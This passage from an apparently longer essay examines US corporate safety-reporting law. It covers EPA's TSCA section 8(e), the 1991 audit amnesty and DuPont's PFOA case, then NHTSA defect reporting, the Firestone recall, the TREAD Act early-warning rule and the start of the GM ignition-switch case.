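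"Immediately" meant that the report had to reach EPA within 15 working days. The proposal had allowed 15 calendar days, which companies said was too short for their usual internal procedures. EPA gave them the extra days but told them to speed up those procedures. It lengthened the deadline to 30 calendar days in 2003. Spills that seriously threatened people or wildlife required a telephone call at once.

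The exception for what EPA already knows is narrow. A company need not report results that EPA has published, results that somebody has properly reported to EPA under another law it administers, articles listed by one of six abstracting services, or findings that merely confirm a well-established effect. In 1978, telling a different federal agency did not exempt a company from telling EPA.

### A rat study, step by step

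Suppose a company makes a glue hardener at a single plant, where nine workers handle it. The company pays an outside laboratory to test the hardener on pregnant rats. On Monday, June 4, 1979, the laboratory calls the company's toxicologist to say that nine of the 25 high-dose litters include pups with malformed spines, compared with one of the 25 litters whose mothers received none. The laboratory's written report is due in the fall.

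The laboratory has no duty to tell EPA, but the company does, because it manufactures the hardener. The company obtained the information on June 4, because a toxicologist can appreciate the significance of malformed pups. The result is preliminary, but it comes from a controlled experiment, and chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred experiments. The result therefore reasonably supports the conclusion that the hardener can cause birth defects, though nobody knows whether it would do so in humans.

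Birth defects are among the gravest effects, so it doesn't matter that only nine people are exposed. The study is unpublished, and the company has no reason to think EPA has seen it. The company must get its report to EPA by Monday, June 25, months before the laboratory finishes its own report.

The company would also have had to report the result if 9,000 workers had handled the hardener, or if anyone could buy it in a hardware store. The same was true if it had made only a small batch for research, according to EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991). But the guide exempts a company from reporting what it learns about a chemical after it has stopped dealing in it. If the company had closed the hardener line in May, it would not have had to report the result, even if its nine workers had handled the hardener for years.

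Exposure matters more when the effect is less serious. Suppose the pups are healthy, and the only finding is the LD50, the dose that kills half of the adult rats that swallow it. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers, gives cutoffs that the agency worked out in the 1990s. A company should report an LD50 below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight whatever the exposure. Between 50 and 500, whether to report depends on exposure, and above 500 the result is not reportable.

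| Finding in rats | Nine workers at one plant | Glue sold to households |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed pups | Report | Report |
| LD50 of 30 mg/kg | Report | Report |
| LD50 of 200 mg/kg | Probably no report | Probably report |
| LD50 of 2,000 mg/kg | No report | No report |

Only in the third row does the number of people exposed change the answer, and there the company has to use its judgment.

The company had to report the hardener's danger even though only nine people were exposed. If EPA had multiplied the severity of an effect by the number of people exposed, the hardener would have scored a thousandth as much as an equally harmful chemical handled by 9,000 people, and the company could reasonably have said nothing. But a company knows only about its own workers and, at best, its customers. Another firm may sell the same chemical to hospitals, or start to next year. EPA can find this out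 and then consider exposure for itself. Kahan describes how the agency's staff evaluated each notice, wrote a status report on the chemical and recommended what to do. They sometimes recommended doing nothing because companies made so little of the chemical.

### The dispute over vagueness

Companies complained that they could not tell what EPA wanted. Kahan listed some of the phrases they had to apply, including "strongly implicated," "pronounced bioaccumulation" (a heavy build-up of a chemical in living things) and "non-trivial adverse effect." He observed that scientists do not agree on what is trivial. He still thought EPA had made a fairly good attempt at objective criteria for a decision that had to depend on the facts of each case.

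EPA accepted some of the commenters' objections. It had named skin complaints and nausea as possible early signs of serious illness, but dropped both examples after commenters called them poorly chosen. It also stopped treating a chemical's persistence in the environment as reportable by itself. Other replies were less helpful. Commenters who found the criteria hard to apply asked how to tell reportable data from the results of routine tests, such as an LD50. EPA answered that an unexpected effect in a routine test might be reportable if it met the criteria.

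The few numbers in the policy statement did not remove the need for judgment. A company had to report that a chemical built up in fish to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the water within 30 days, but only if there was also potential for "widespread exposure" and some "non-trivial" harm. A company with exact measurements therefore still had to interpret those terms. In the proposal, EPA's two measures of build-up had not matched, and the agency admitted a numerical error.

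EPA made its fullest argument against fixed thresholds later, when it considered setting reportable amounts for chemicals found in soil, water or air. It rejected the idea because the same amount of a chemical can be far more dangerous in one place than in another (EPA, 1993). A drum of solvent leaking into a town's well, for example, is more dangerous than one leaking onto a concrete floor. This is a good argument against a fixed amount for every spill, but it does not show that EPA had to leave "non-trivial" undefined. The agency's own LD50 cutoffs show that it could set clear limits for a standard test, and in 2003 it conceded that contamination at or below certain official safety levels need not be reported.

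But replacing the general standard with a list would have been a mistake. A list can include only the chemicals and effects that somebody has already thought of, and section 8(e) is meant to cover the others. No list would have included the glue hardener in June 1979. The companies reasonably asked for numerical criteria where a test is routine, but EPA was right to keep a broad phrase for everything else.

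The vagueness and a fine of $25,000 a day pushed cautious companies to report almost anything. By June 6, 1978, EPA had received more than 200 notices. Kahan obtained many of them and found that companies often attached a study while denying that it showed a substantial risk. Velsicol, a chemical company that reported often, put such a disclaimer in every notice. It once reported an allergic reaction in one employee who had also worked with many other chemicals, and EPA decided that no action was needed. Kahan wondered whether some companies were being too careful, but he advised those in doubt to report and to include a disclaimer, partly because injured customers might try to use the notice as evidence in court.

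A less cautious company could use the same vagueness to stay silent. Kahan thought it legitimate to seek a second opinion if one scientist wanted to report on the basis of questionable data. He also warned that if EPA investigated, any document showing that a company's scientists believed there was a substantial risk could support a penalty. The warning was sound legal advice, but it also gave managers a reason to discourage scientists from writing such beliefs down.

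He also did not expect EPA to start checking for late reports soon, because its staff were busy compiling an inventory of the chemicals on the market. Even a diligent inspector would have had trouble knowing where to look, because the 200 notices covered only what companies had decided to report. A company that decided a finding did not qualify did not have to tell EPA that it had considered the question.

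## Chemicals: the audit amnesty and the DuPont case, 1991 to 2006

By 1991 EPA had brought a number of formal cases under section 8(e). According to EPA, almost all of them concerned animal studies that companies had reported late. The cases gave the agency a rare look at findings that firms had decided not to send. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes a mistake that several of the cases seemed to share. A company would evaluate a serious result further before "wrongly discounting" it on the weight of the evidence, meaning everything known about the chemical, for and against.

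The maker of the glue hardener, for example, could have found plausible reasons not to report its rat study. The high dose had made the mothers ill, and sick rats may have malformed pups whatever made them sick. The hardener was also still a laboratory product, so the company believed that nobody was exposed to it. EPA rejected both arguments in its notice, and told companies not to explain away extra tumors by weighing them against other evidence. Scientists have to reason in these ways when they decide whether a chemical needs restricting, but these companies were doing it alone, before EPA had seen the study, and with their own products at stake.

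Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law and that its penalties discouraged them from looking through old files. EPA denied the first charge, but the second had some merit. A company that found a 1981 study in its archive in 1991 would have to report it, and the study's date would suggest that the company had broken the law for ten years. At $25,000 a day, the penalty could reach $91 million.

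### A fixed price for each late study

EPA responded by announcing the Compliance Audit Program on February 1, 1991. A company that joined agreed to search its own files for studies it should have reported and to pay $15,000 for each one that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA gave up any further civil claim against the company for reporting those studies late. EPA also warned that it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

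Under the original agreement, each study a company submitted counted as a violation of the act. EPA softened this term in April after hearing from the industry. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) let a company pay without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Everything the company sent would count as a single prior violation if it broke section 8(e) again. EPA also gave companies about four more months, until February 1992, to finish searching, with further extensions for those with many documents to read.

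Suppose a company is a year late in reporting one animal study. Joining the amnesty costs $6,000. If the company stays out, it pays nothing unless EPA finds the study, in which case the statutory maximum penalty is about $9.1 million. Assuming EPA would impose the maximum, joining is cheaper on average if the chance of EPA finding the study is greater than about 1 in 1,500.

But the maximum is a poor forecast of what a company would pay. A later EPA penalty policy included an appendix of caps on per-day violations. Hewlett-Packard's case gives a more realistic figure. The company settled a case over other parts of the act by agreeing to a similar audit, with its penalties capped at $600,000. It turned up nine reports of substantial risk, and EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* states that each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

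The table gives the chance of discovery above which joining was the cheaper choice, using both figures:

| Late animal studies | Price of joining | If each would cost $9.1 million | If each would cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 170 |
| 85 | $510,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 170 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The offer was best for the companies with the most to report, because a company reached the penalty cap with its 167th animal study and paid nothing more for any further studies.

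The table leaves out the cost of lawsuits and the cost of the search, which for an old company meant reading decades of files. If a study was likely to lead to claims worth $20 million once it became public, a company had little reason to hand it over to save $1 million in penalties. The program was therefore probably best at getting companies to submit the studies they feared least.

### What the yield shows about compliance

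The program ended on May 15, 1996, and EPA announced the settlements that October. According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies took part, and the agency received about 10,500 submissions from them, an average of 85 per company. At $6,000 each, the submissions would have cost $63 million, but any company that reached the cap paid less than that per submission.

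The audit program brought in far more submissions than EPA had received through the normal process. When the program began, the agency had published status reports on the first 778 notices, which covered most of the law's first 14 years. Even if EPA had received twice that many by 1991, or about 1,560, and only one in five audit submissions was legally required, the companies would have been withholding about 2,100 reportable studies, more than the whole industry had sent in. Compliance before 1991 must have been very poor, at least among the firms that joined.

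The figure of 10,500 is not a count of violations, however, because companies had a financial reason to submit doubtful studies. A company could submit such a study for $6,000, but if it left the study out and EPA later disagreed, it faced the ordinary penalties. Once it had reached the cap, it had no financial reason to leave anything out. EPA said in April 1991 that it did not want companies to see a "data dump" as their best strategy. The companies admitted nothing when they settled, so the settlements do not establish which studies they should have reported.

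The number could also be too low. Only 123 of the thousands of companies that handled chemicals joined the audit, and nobody outside those companies checked their files. The companies searched mainly for studies of toxic effects, because EPA postponed and then canceled a second stage of the audit, on contamination of soil, water and air. The count also does not show how many of the studies described a danger to anybody.

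The program seems to have changed firms' reporting habits. EPA had received about 110 notices a year until mid-1991, assuming a generous total of 1,560. From then until November 2013, it received about 320 a year, not counting those submitted under the audit. Some of the increase may be due to clearer instructions rather than guilt.

### Clearer instructions, and a longer deadline

EPA published the reporting guide in June 1991 to help companies decide what to report from their files. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, had supplied test cases for it. In one, a company gave each rat a single dose of a chemical, and the rats given higher doses became lethargic, lost their coordination and had convulsions. EPA answered that convulsions in animals that are not dying point to nervous system damage, and that companies cannot dismiss them as a "system overload" caused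 by a huge dose.

The guide also narrowed the 1978 exemption for results that confirmed a well-established effect. A company must report if it finds a known effect at a lower dose than before, or confirms a serious effect that scientists had only suspected. It may also have to report new findings of exposure, such as significant amounts of a known poison in a town's groundwater, even if it has learned nothing new about the poison's effects.

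Some companies had been sending findings to EPA on time but labeling them "For Your Information," a category for voluntary notices. EPA issued notices of noncompliance for this. The label mattered even though the agency had the information, because its staff always processed mandatory reports first. A company could use the voluntary label to avoid suggesting that its product posed a substantial risk, and its finding would then wait behind the mandatory reports.

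Contamination was much harder to write rules for. Companies considering the audit asked what the 1978 policy meant by "widespread and previously unsuspected" contamination, and EPA concluded that the passage needed rewriting. It suspended the passage in June 1991 and did not replace it until June 2003, so for 12 years companies had to rely on the wording of the statute.

EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) requires a report when a chemical known to cause serious harm is found in the environment, the contamination is widespread and previously unsuspected, and significant exposure has occurred or is substantially likely. The chemical's presence alone is not enough. Industry commenters had pressed for most of these conditions. They also argued that companies should not have to search old files under what was essentially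 a new standard, and EPA agreed. Contamination data from before June 3, 2003 became reportable only if new information led a company to review it and the old and new information together met the conditions.

The guidance could have been clearer about who must not have suspected the contamination. The sensible reading is that EPA must not have known, because if the company's own suspicions counted, a firm that had known about a polluted well for years would have a better excuse for not reporting it than one that found out yesterday. EPA applies this reading in its advice on blood tests, which says that new results for a chemical with known serious effects are reportable if they show a level of exposure "previously unknown to the Administrator," but not if they fall within the range already recorded in national health surveys.

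The 2003 guidance also extended the reporting deadline from 15 working days to 30 calendar days. The maker of the glue hardener, which learned of its malformed pups on June 4, would now have until July 4 instead of June 25. EPA explained that companies had asked for more time, that federal paperwork rules normally allow at least 30 days for a written response, and that the delay would not harm its work. This seems right, since nine extra days matter little compared with the nine years that a study has been in a file. The guidance has been in place for well over two decades. In its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, EPA promised a draft update for public comment in 2026.

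### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont made Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, using PFOA, a soap-like chemical it bought from 3M. PFOA stays in human blood for years. In 1981 3M told DuPont that a study had found eye defects in the unborn pups of rats given PFOA. DuPont moved women out of the jobs that exposed them to PFOA.

DuPont also tested the blood of workers who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and found that PFOA had passed from at least one mother to her baby. Of the seven births in the company's records, two were of babies with eye defects. Eye defects are rare, but seven births are far too few to prove a cause. 3M later attributed the damage in the rats to how the laboratory had cut the tissue. DuPont did not tell EPA that PFOA had crossed the human placenta.

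In 1984 DuPont employees collected tap water from communities near the plant on both sides of the Ohio River, and the company found PFOA in it. By 1991 DuPont had set a guideline of one part per billion for PFOA in the public's drinking water and had results from a local supply above that level. It did not report these results either. In 1997 EPA asked for toxicological information on PFOA under the plant's hazardous-waste permit, and DuPont again left out the placental finding.

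EPA learned of the findings in March 2001, when a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of people living near the plant sent the agency documents from the company's files. On July 8, 2004, EPA filed a complaint charging DuPont with two violations of section 8(e), for not reporting the placenta and water findings, and a third violation for its incomplete answer in 1997. In December it filed another complaint, over blood tests of 12 residents that showed high levels of PFOA.

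DuPont denied that it had broken the law, arguing that the information did not support a conclusion of substantial risk because nobody had shown that PFOA harmed people at the levels in question. The argument had some merit. Many chemicals cross the placenta without doing any known damage, and a company that sets a cautious guideline for drinking water does not expect people to fall ill as soon as the water exceeds it. DuPont's position was stronger on the water than on the placenta, since EPA had suspended its instructions on contamination in the same year that the company's results exceeded the guideline. The statute still applied, but it was harder to tell what DuPont had to report.

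The argument is much weaker for the evidence that PFOA crossed the placenta, because DuPont had evidence of both a serious effect and human exposure. The rat study suggested that PFOA could cause birth defects, and the blood tests showed that it was reaching human fetuses. A company that considers these findings separately can call the rat study inconclusive, since animals are not people, and describe the blood test result as a trace of a chemical that has never hurt anyone. EPA had said in 1978 that companies must combine such evidence.

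DuPont's own conduct in 1981 also counts against it. It moved women out of their jobs because of the rat study, so it plainly thought the study might matter. 3M's later doubts about the study did not excuse DuPont from sending an initial report, because DuPont could have included those doubts in a follow-up.

A company can avoid reporting in this way without forging data or shredding files. Its scientists may be sincere, and each of their judgments may be defensible on its own. But the company can go on for 20 years calling the hazard unproven when it finds exposure, and calling the exposure familiar or harmless when it finds a hazard. An outsider can object only after seeing the findings side by side.

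### The price of twenty years' silence

DuPont settled on December 14, 2005, before any judge had ruled on its argument. Without admitting liability, it agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, including research into how related chemicals break down. The settlement covered eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e), and included four that EPA had found since filing its complaints. EPA called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law.

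DuPont's penalty was still small compared with what the law allowed. The placental finding was about 7,200 days late when EPA learned of it. The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day until January 1997, when an inflation adjustment raised it to $27,500, so the maximum for that violation alone was roughly $180 million. The late water results added about $90 million to the maximum. DuPont's penalty for all eight violations was less than 4 percent of the combined maximum for these two.

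EPA could not have counted on a penalty near the maximum. The government normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so EPA needed to treat DuPont's failure to report as a violation that continued every day until 2001. According to EPA, a federal appeals court had accepted similar reasoning in a case over contaminated soil. But a court might not have accepted it for an unsent report.

DuPont's sales in 2005 were about $26.6 billion, so the penalty equaled roughly three and a half hours of sales. A penalty that small could hurt the company's reputation but could hardly have affected a decision about whether to keep making Teflon.

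3M settled too, in April 2006, after auditing its own compliance and disclosing what it found. It paid about $1.5 million for 244 violations of the act, some for reporting substantial risks late and others for breaking different rules. That was about $6,200 per violation, close to the amount EPA had set for an animal study in 1991. DuPont, which had waited for somebody else to tell EPA, paid about $1.3 million per violation, or 200 times as much.

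A company that considered only penalties, and expected the same treatment, would therefore report if it saw more than a 1 in 200 chance that EPA would find out. In 1991 DuPont could have reported the placental finding through the audit program for a $15,000 penalty. By then it had kept the finding to itself for ten years, and EPA had not asked about it.

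## Cars: Firestone and the early-warning rule, 2000 to 2009

The 1966 car law, now 49 U.S.C. 30118(c), requires a maker of vehicles or replacement equipment to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect relates to safety. The duty began only when the company reached that conclusion, so carmakers could often avoid the argument DuPont had to make, that its findings did not amount to a substantial risk.

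The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* then requires the company to report within five working days of its defect determination, which is its decision that a safety defect exists. The five days start only when the company makes that decision, however long it takes to do so. International Harvester, a truck maker, asked for 15 days, according to Carter's *FMVSR Interpretation* (1971), but the limit stayed at five.

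In a case over General Motors' X-cars, a federal court said that a carmaker must report a safety defect if it "should have determined" that one existed, even if it declined to reach a conclusion. But NHTSA has to prove what the company should have concluded, which requires the company's files. It can demand them in an investigation, though it needs some reason to open one. *Don't TREAD on Me* (McDonald, 2001) notes that the government lost the X-car case.

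McDonald, a lawyer at Volkswagen, also cites an industry estimate that carmakers had begun nearly 80 percent of recalls without NHTSA's involvement, so the duty seems to have worked for most defects. The legal test for a defect is not very demanding either. Courts ask whether a "significant" number of parts, meaning only more than a trivial number, have failed in normal use, but NHTSA cannot count failures that nobody has told it about.

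### Who knew what about the Firestone tires

Firestone, the American subsidiary of Japan's Bridgestone, made the ATX and Wilderness tires that came with many Ford Explorers. The tread on some of these tires came off while the vehicle was moving, and some of the Explorers rolled over.

NHTSA received about 46 complaints about the tires between March 1990 and February 2000, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2001). The insurer State Farm had also sent it limited information about claims in July 1998. Firestone had made about 47 million of the tires, so NHTSA had roughly one complaint for every million. *Firestone Tire Recall*, a report for Congress by Rothberg, Bass and Thompson (2001), explains that the agency was screening 40,000 to 50,000 complaints of all kinds each year and did not think it had enough evidence to investigate the tires.

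By about February 2000, Firestone had recorded 193 injury claims and 2,288 property damage claims, and it was a defendant in 66 lawsuits over the tires. That was more than 50 claims for every complaint NHTSA had received. The agency learned of the claims only after it opened an investigation, because Firestone did not have to report them unless asked and did not volunteer them.

In August 1999 Ford offered to replace Wilderness tires on Explorers in the Persian Gulf region, saying that local conditions could make the tread separate and the driver lose control. It made similar offers in Malaysia and Thailand in February 2000 and in Venezuela that May. Firestone knew about all of them, and neither company told NHTSA. If Ford had made the offers in the United States, it would have had to send the agency copies of its notices, but the rule did not apply abroad. The FDA had closed a similar gap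 for approved drugs in 1985, after the Oraflex deaths in Belfast.

In February 2000 a Houston television station broadcast a program about the tires, and NHTSA received another 44 complaints by May 2, when it opened a formal investigation. Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tires on August 9, when only about 6.5 million were still in use. It filed its defect report five working days later, on August 16, which was on time if counted from the announcement. But Firestone had held more than 2,000 claims for at least six months.

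Rothberg and colleagues write that NHTSA had reports of 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries by January 2001. *Separations, Blow-Outs, and Fallout* (McDonald 2004) collects later estimates of American deaths, which range from 271 to 476.

It is less clear when either company understood the significance of its data. Ford told Congress that it did not know of a defect until Firestone gave it the claims data in July 2000, and that carmakers do not normally provide the warranty on tires. Firestone said its traditional checks of tire performance had found nothing wrong. Senator John McCain doubted both companies and cited a Washington Post article about a mid-1998 Firestone document showing a dramatic increase in claims.

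Firestone's account could be true. Its files contained only about one claim for every 19,000 tires. In the summer of 2000, the companies broke the claims down and found that a disproportionate number came from one tire size and from one factory, in Decatur, Illinois. A company can keep thousands of claims for years without analyzing them for a defect, and the old rule gave it little reason to analyze them.

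### What the TREAD Act changed

President Clinton signed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act on November 1, 2000, less than three months after the Firestone recall. McDonald thinks Congress rushed the act because it wanted a consumer law to show voters before the election. The act was not easy to apply. In 2002 NHTSA's administrator, a physician, told Congress that he had learned the human body in four years but had barely scratched the surface of the act in six months.

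The act left the five-day defect notice in place and added duties that do not depend on a company's conclusion about safety. It required NHTSA to write a rule requiring early-warning data. It also required companies to report a recall or other safety campaign abroad within five working days if the vehicles or equipment were identical or substantially similar to those they sold in the United States. Under this requirement, Ford would have had to report its offer in the Persian Gulf within a week of deciding to make it.

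The act also raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million. This was still far less than the cost of a large recall. McDonald reports that the August 2000 recall cost Firestone more than $1.1 billion, over 70 times the new maximum. Lawsuits were a better reason to act early than the penalty, since Firestone set aside $800 million for them.

Finally, the act allows a prison sentence of up to 15 years for anyone who falsifies or withholds information with the specific intent to mislead the government about a safety defect that had already killed or seriously injured someone. A safe harbor exempts people from punishment under this provision if they did not know, at the time, that the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury, and if they correct the report within a reasonable time. The Justice Department can bring a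 case only if the Secretary of Transportation asks for one.

The safe harbor gives an employee who has submitted a false table a reason to correct it, which is probably worth losing an occasional prosecution. A larger limitation is that the crime covers the reporting requirements of section 30166, which include the early-warning data, but not the duty to report a defect determination, which is in section 30118. Under this provision, a manager risks prison for leaving deaths out of a quarterly report to hide a defect, but generally not for repeatedly postponing the defect determination.

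### What a carmaker sends every quarter

NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (July 2002) set out the early-warning rule, 49 CFR Part 579. The rule originally required full quarterly reports from companies that made or sold at least 500 light vehicles (mostly cars, pickups and sport utility vehicles) a year in the United States. The same threshold applied separately to motorcycles, to trailers, and to heavier trucks and buses. All child-seat makers and most tire makers also had to file, whatever their size, but their reports covered fewer categories. Everyone else, including most parts makers, had to report only deaths.

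A large carmaker sends the following:

| Subject | What NHTSA receives |
|---|---|
| Deaths | A record of each incident, including some abroad |
| Injuries | A record of each incident in the United States |
| Property damage | The number of claims |
| Consumer complaints | The number of complaints |
| Warranty repairs | The number of claims paid, including free repairs after the warranty has ended |
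| Field reports | The number of reports on failures from staff, dealers and owners of vehicle fleets, with copies of some of them |
| Production | The number of vehicles made |

Suppose a woman's power steering fails and she drives into a neighbor's fence. Her call to the carmaker's customer line is a consumer complaint. If a dealer replaces the steering motor for free and bills the carmaker, the bill is a warranty claim. If the dealer's mechanic also writes to the carmaker about the failed motor, that letter is a field report, which the carmaker counts but does not have to copy to NHTSA. The neighbor's written demand for a new fence is a property damage claim. But if the woman also breaks her wrist and demands compensation, the carmaker reports the crash as an injury instead of counting the property damage claim.

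A company's duty to report does not depend on its deciding that a part was defective. A field report counts even if the company thinks it has no merit. The company must report a death or injury in the United States if someone makes a claim against it or notifies it of an allegation that a possible defect was to blame. It must report a death abroad only if there is a claim and the vehicle is the same as or substantially similar to one sold in the United States.

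The carmaker sorts its counts by make, model and model year, going back ten model years, and then by component code. Light vehicles have twenty codes, including steering, suspension, brakes, the electrical system, air bags, seats and tires, as well as fire and rollover. NHTSA chose them from the systems that had most often led to recalls, and decided against an "other" code because it did not think the numbers would be usable. The counts therefore leave out complaints about minor problems such as stained upholstery, but also complaints about dangerous parts that fit none of the codes.

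The report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, so a complaint from January 2 may not reach NHTSA until April 30, almost four months later. The agency planned to begin with the spring of 2003 but received the first reports around December of that year.

The rule on when a company is treated as knowing what its employees know is looser for cars than for medical devices. GM and Nissan pointed out that they could not poll every employee about complaints heard from neighbors, so NHTSA agreed to count only complaints received through the company's usual channels, such as its customer line, its website or letters to its president.

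### How a signal appears, and how a code can hide it

Suppose a company has 400,000 sedans and 50,000 vans of the same model year on the road. Each quarter it pays about 20 steering claims per 100,000 sedans. The vans start at the same rate, but then their steering motors begin to fail.

The table gives paid warranty claims, with the rate per 100,000 vehicles in parentheses. The last two columns show what NHTSA would receive if dealers entered most of the failed motors as electrical faults, on top of 400 ordinary electrical claims each quarter.

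| Quarter | Sedan: steering | Van: steering, coded correctly | Van: steering, miscoded | Van: electrical, miscoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 (20) | 10 (20) | 10 (20) | 400 (800) |
| 2 | 84 (21) | 14 (28) | 10 (20) | 404 (808) |
| 3 | 76 (19) | 24 (48) | 11 (22) | 413 (826) |
| 4 | 80 (20) | 40 (80) | 12 (24) | 428 (856) |

The van's rate of steering claims reveals the problem: it is more than double the sedan's by the third quarter and four times as high by the fourth. Chance would almost never turn an expected 10 claims into 40. An analyst who looked only at the number of claims would worry more about the sedan, which has at least twice as many in every quarter. Even with the rates, the analyst would not know whether the motors were failing dangerously or just making a noise, but NHTSA could ask the company for the repair records.

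If the company files the same failures under the wrong codes, they barely show in the data. Steering claims for the van rise from 10 to 12, which is too small a change to indicate a problem, and electrical claims rise by 7 percent, which could also be chance. The company has still reported every failed motor, and it may not have meant to deceive anyone, since an electric steering motor is arguably an electrical part.

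The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the carmakers' trade group, told NHTSA that the people who take complaints often lack the training to code them accurately by component. NHTSA answered that drivers' observations were often its first hint of a defect. That is a good reason to collect complaints, but it does not solve the problem of inaccurate coding.

### The objections: noise, cost and secrecy

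Several companies wanted the rule to exclude complaints. They said that most had nothing to do with safety, and that NHTSA already received complaints directly from drivers. NHTSA replied that consumers are more likely to complain to the manufacturer. In 1996 it had opened an investigation of a release button on infant car seats after four complaints, and then learned that the manufacturer had 328. Two years later it investigated a harness buckle after two complaints, and the manufacturer had 92. Both companies took corrective action. Complaints from consumers and others, such as police departments and school bus fleets, had prompted more than 75 percent of NHTSA's investigations.

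NHTSA also refused to limit the count to complaints that alleged a safety defect. It said companies often took a narrower view of safety than it did, and might search their mail for that phrase and ignore the rest. NHTSA was clearly right, because few people whose steering has failed will call it a "safety-related defect" when they complain.

GM had a fair point about duplication, because one failure can produce a complaint, a warranty claim and a lawsuit. NHTSA reduced the overlap by excluding claims from its definition of a complaint, but the woman with the broken steering motor would still appear more than once. Duplication matters less for spotting a trend than for counting failures, because if every failure produces about two entries, a doubling of failures still doubles the total.

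The TREAD Act forbids requirements that are "unduly burdensome," given what they cost and how well NHTSA can use the information. But some of the exemptions that companies asked for would have created more work. NHTSA had considered leaving out property damage claims of $1,000 or less, and carmakers suggested $2,500. Many claims do not state an amount, so someone would have had to estimate it. NHTSA dropped the threshold and asked for the number of all property damage claims involving the listed systems, fire or rollover. It conceded more on field reports. After the Alliance warned that its members alone would have to send more than 45,000 copies, NHTSA agreed to take only those about the listed systems, fires and rollovers.

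Companies also feared that competitors would use the data against them. When Utilimaster, which makes delivery vans, raised this in its comments, NHTSA pointed to its procedure for keeping business information confidential. The agency later made several categories of data confidential automatically. NHTSA's *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more* tells companies to request confidentiality only for property damage claims, deaths and injuries, and the production of light vehicles. The other counts, including complaints, warranty claims and field reports, are already confidential. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation can release confidential information when necessary to carry out the safety law.

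Public Citizen, a consumer group, went to court over the secrecy, and two consulting firms asked NHTSA in 2006 not to change the rule until the public could see the data. The carmakers' concern was reasonable, because a company that pays for repairs after the warranty has ended will report more warranty claims than a less generous competitor, and publishing the counts might hurt its reputation. But if the counts are secret, only NHTSA's staff can notice a problem in them. State Farm had sent the agency information about Firestone tires two years before the recall, and outside analysts might likewise have alerted it to problems in the early-warning data.

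### The amendments of 2007 and 2009

After a few years, NHTSA began to require less information. Its *Reporting of Early Warning Information* (2007) stopped requiring copies of the comments that employees write about company cars they drive for personal use, though companies still had to count them. The comments took time to read and rarely described a defect that NHTSA could not have found in other ways. The agency also removed "sparks" and "smoldering" from its examples of signs of fire and added "melt." Companies no longer had to update a death or injury report for more than a year if it lacked information such as the vehicle's identification number.

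The second set of changes, in the Federal Register (2009), raised the threshold for full reports from 500 vehicles a year to 5,000 for light vehicles, motorcycles, trailers and most heavier trucks. The threshold stayed at 500 for emergency vehicles, and NHTSA lowered it to 100 for buses, which carry many people. Of the 62 companies that had been filing reports on light vehicles, 32 could stop, except for reports of deaths. None of the data from these small companies had led to an investigation that ended in a recall. NHTSA also began to require companies to use the same model names every quarter. If the company in the example had renamed the van in its third report, an analyst might have seen two short series of numbers instead of one rising rate.

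The small companies had contributed little of the data. In the third quarter of 2008, makers of light vehicles reported 10.2 million warranty claims, 770,000 complaints, 390,000 field reports and about 1,200 incidents involving death or injury. They also sent about 20,000 copies of field reports, more than 300 per working day. NHTSA used statistical methods to find unusual rates in the counts, but its staff had to read the copies.

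By September 2009 the early-warning data had prompted or assisted 80 investigations of light vehicles, which led to 35 recalls covering more than 18 million vehicles. This is a respectable result, though NHTSA later missed deadly defects despite having these reports. The figures are an upper limit on what the rule had achieved, because investigations that the data only assisted might have happened anyway. Companies had recalled light vehicles 646 times in the five years to January 2008, so the data contributed to only about one recall in twenty.

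NHTSA had also proposed a new code for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and a way to distinguish vehicles by fuel or propulsion system. Carmakers objected to the cost of changing their databases, and the agency put off the decision. In 2009, a carmaker would still have had to count a stability control fault under an older code, such as brakes, where it could go unnoticed among ordinary repairs, like the van's steering motors.

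## Cars and consumer products: penalties for silence, 2009 to 2026

By 2009, American carmakers had to send NHTSA defect notices, along with early-warning data so the agency could spot defects that companies were slow to admit. Neither duty worked when the ignition switch in some inexpensive General Motors cars began causing deaths.

### GM's ignition switch

The ignition switch GM used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related models was too weak to hold the key in place. A heavy key ring or the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position. The engine then cut out, and if the car crashed, the air bags might not inflate. In *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects*, Barajas (2014) linked the switch to 13 deaths and 31 crashes and reported that GM had known of the problem for more than ten years.

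Knowledge of the defect was scattered around GM. Its engineers at first treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers. In 2006 one of them approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later compared older and newer cars could not see why the problem had stopped. In 2009 a supplier sent GM a report showing that the Cobalt's air bags would not work unless the key was in the run position. In September 2012 a GM engineer explained the whole sequence in an email, from the driver's knee to the air bags. Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, adds in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that senior executives received detailed briefings at about the same time.

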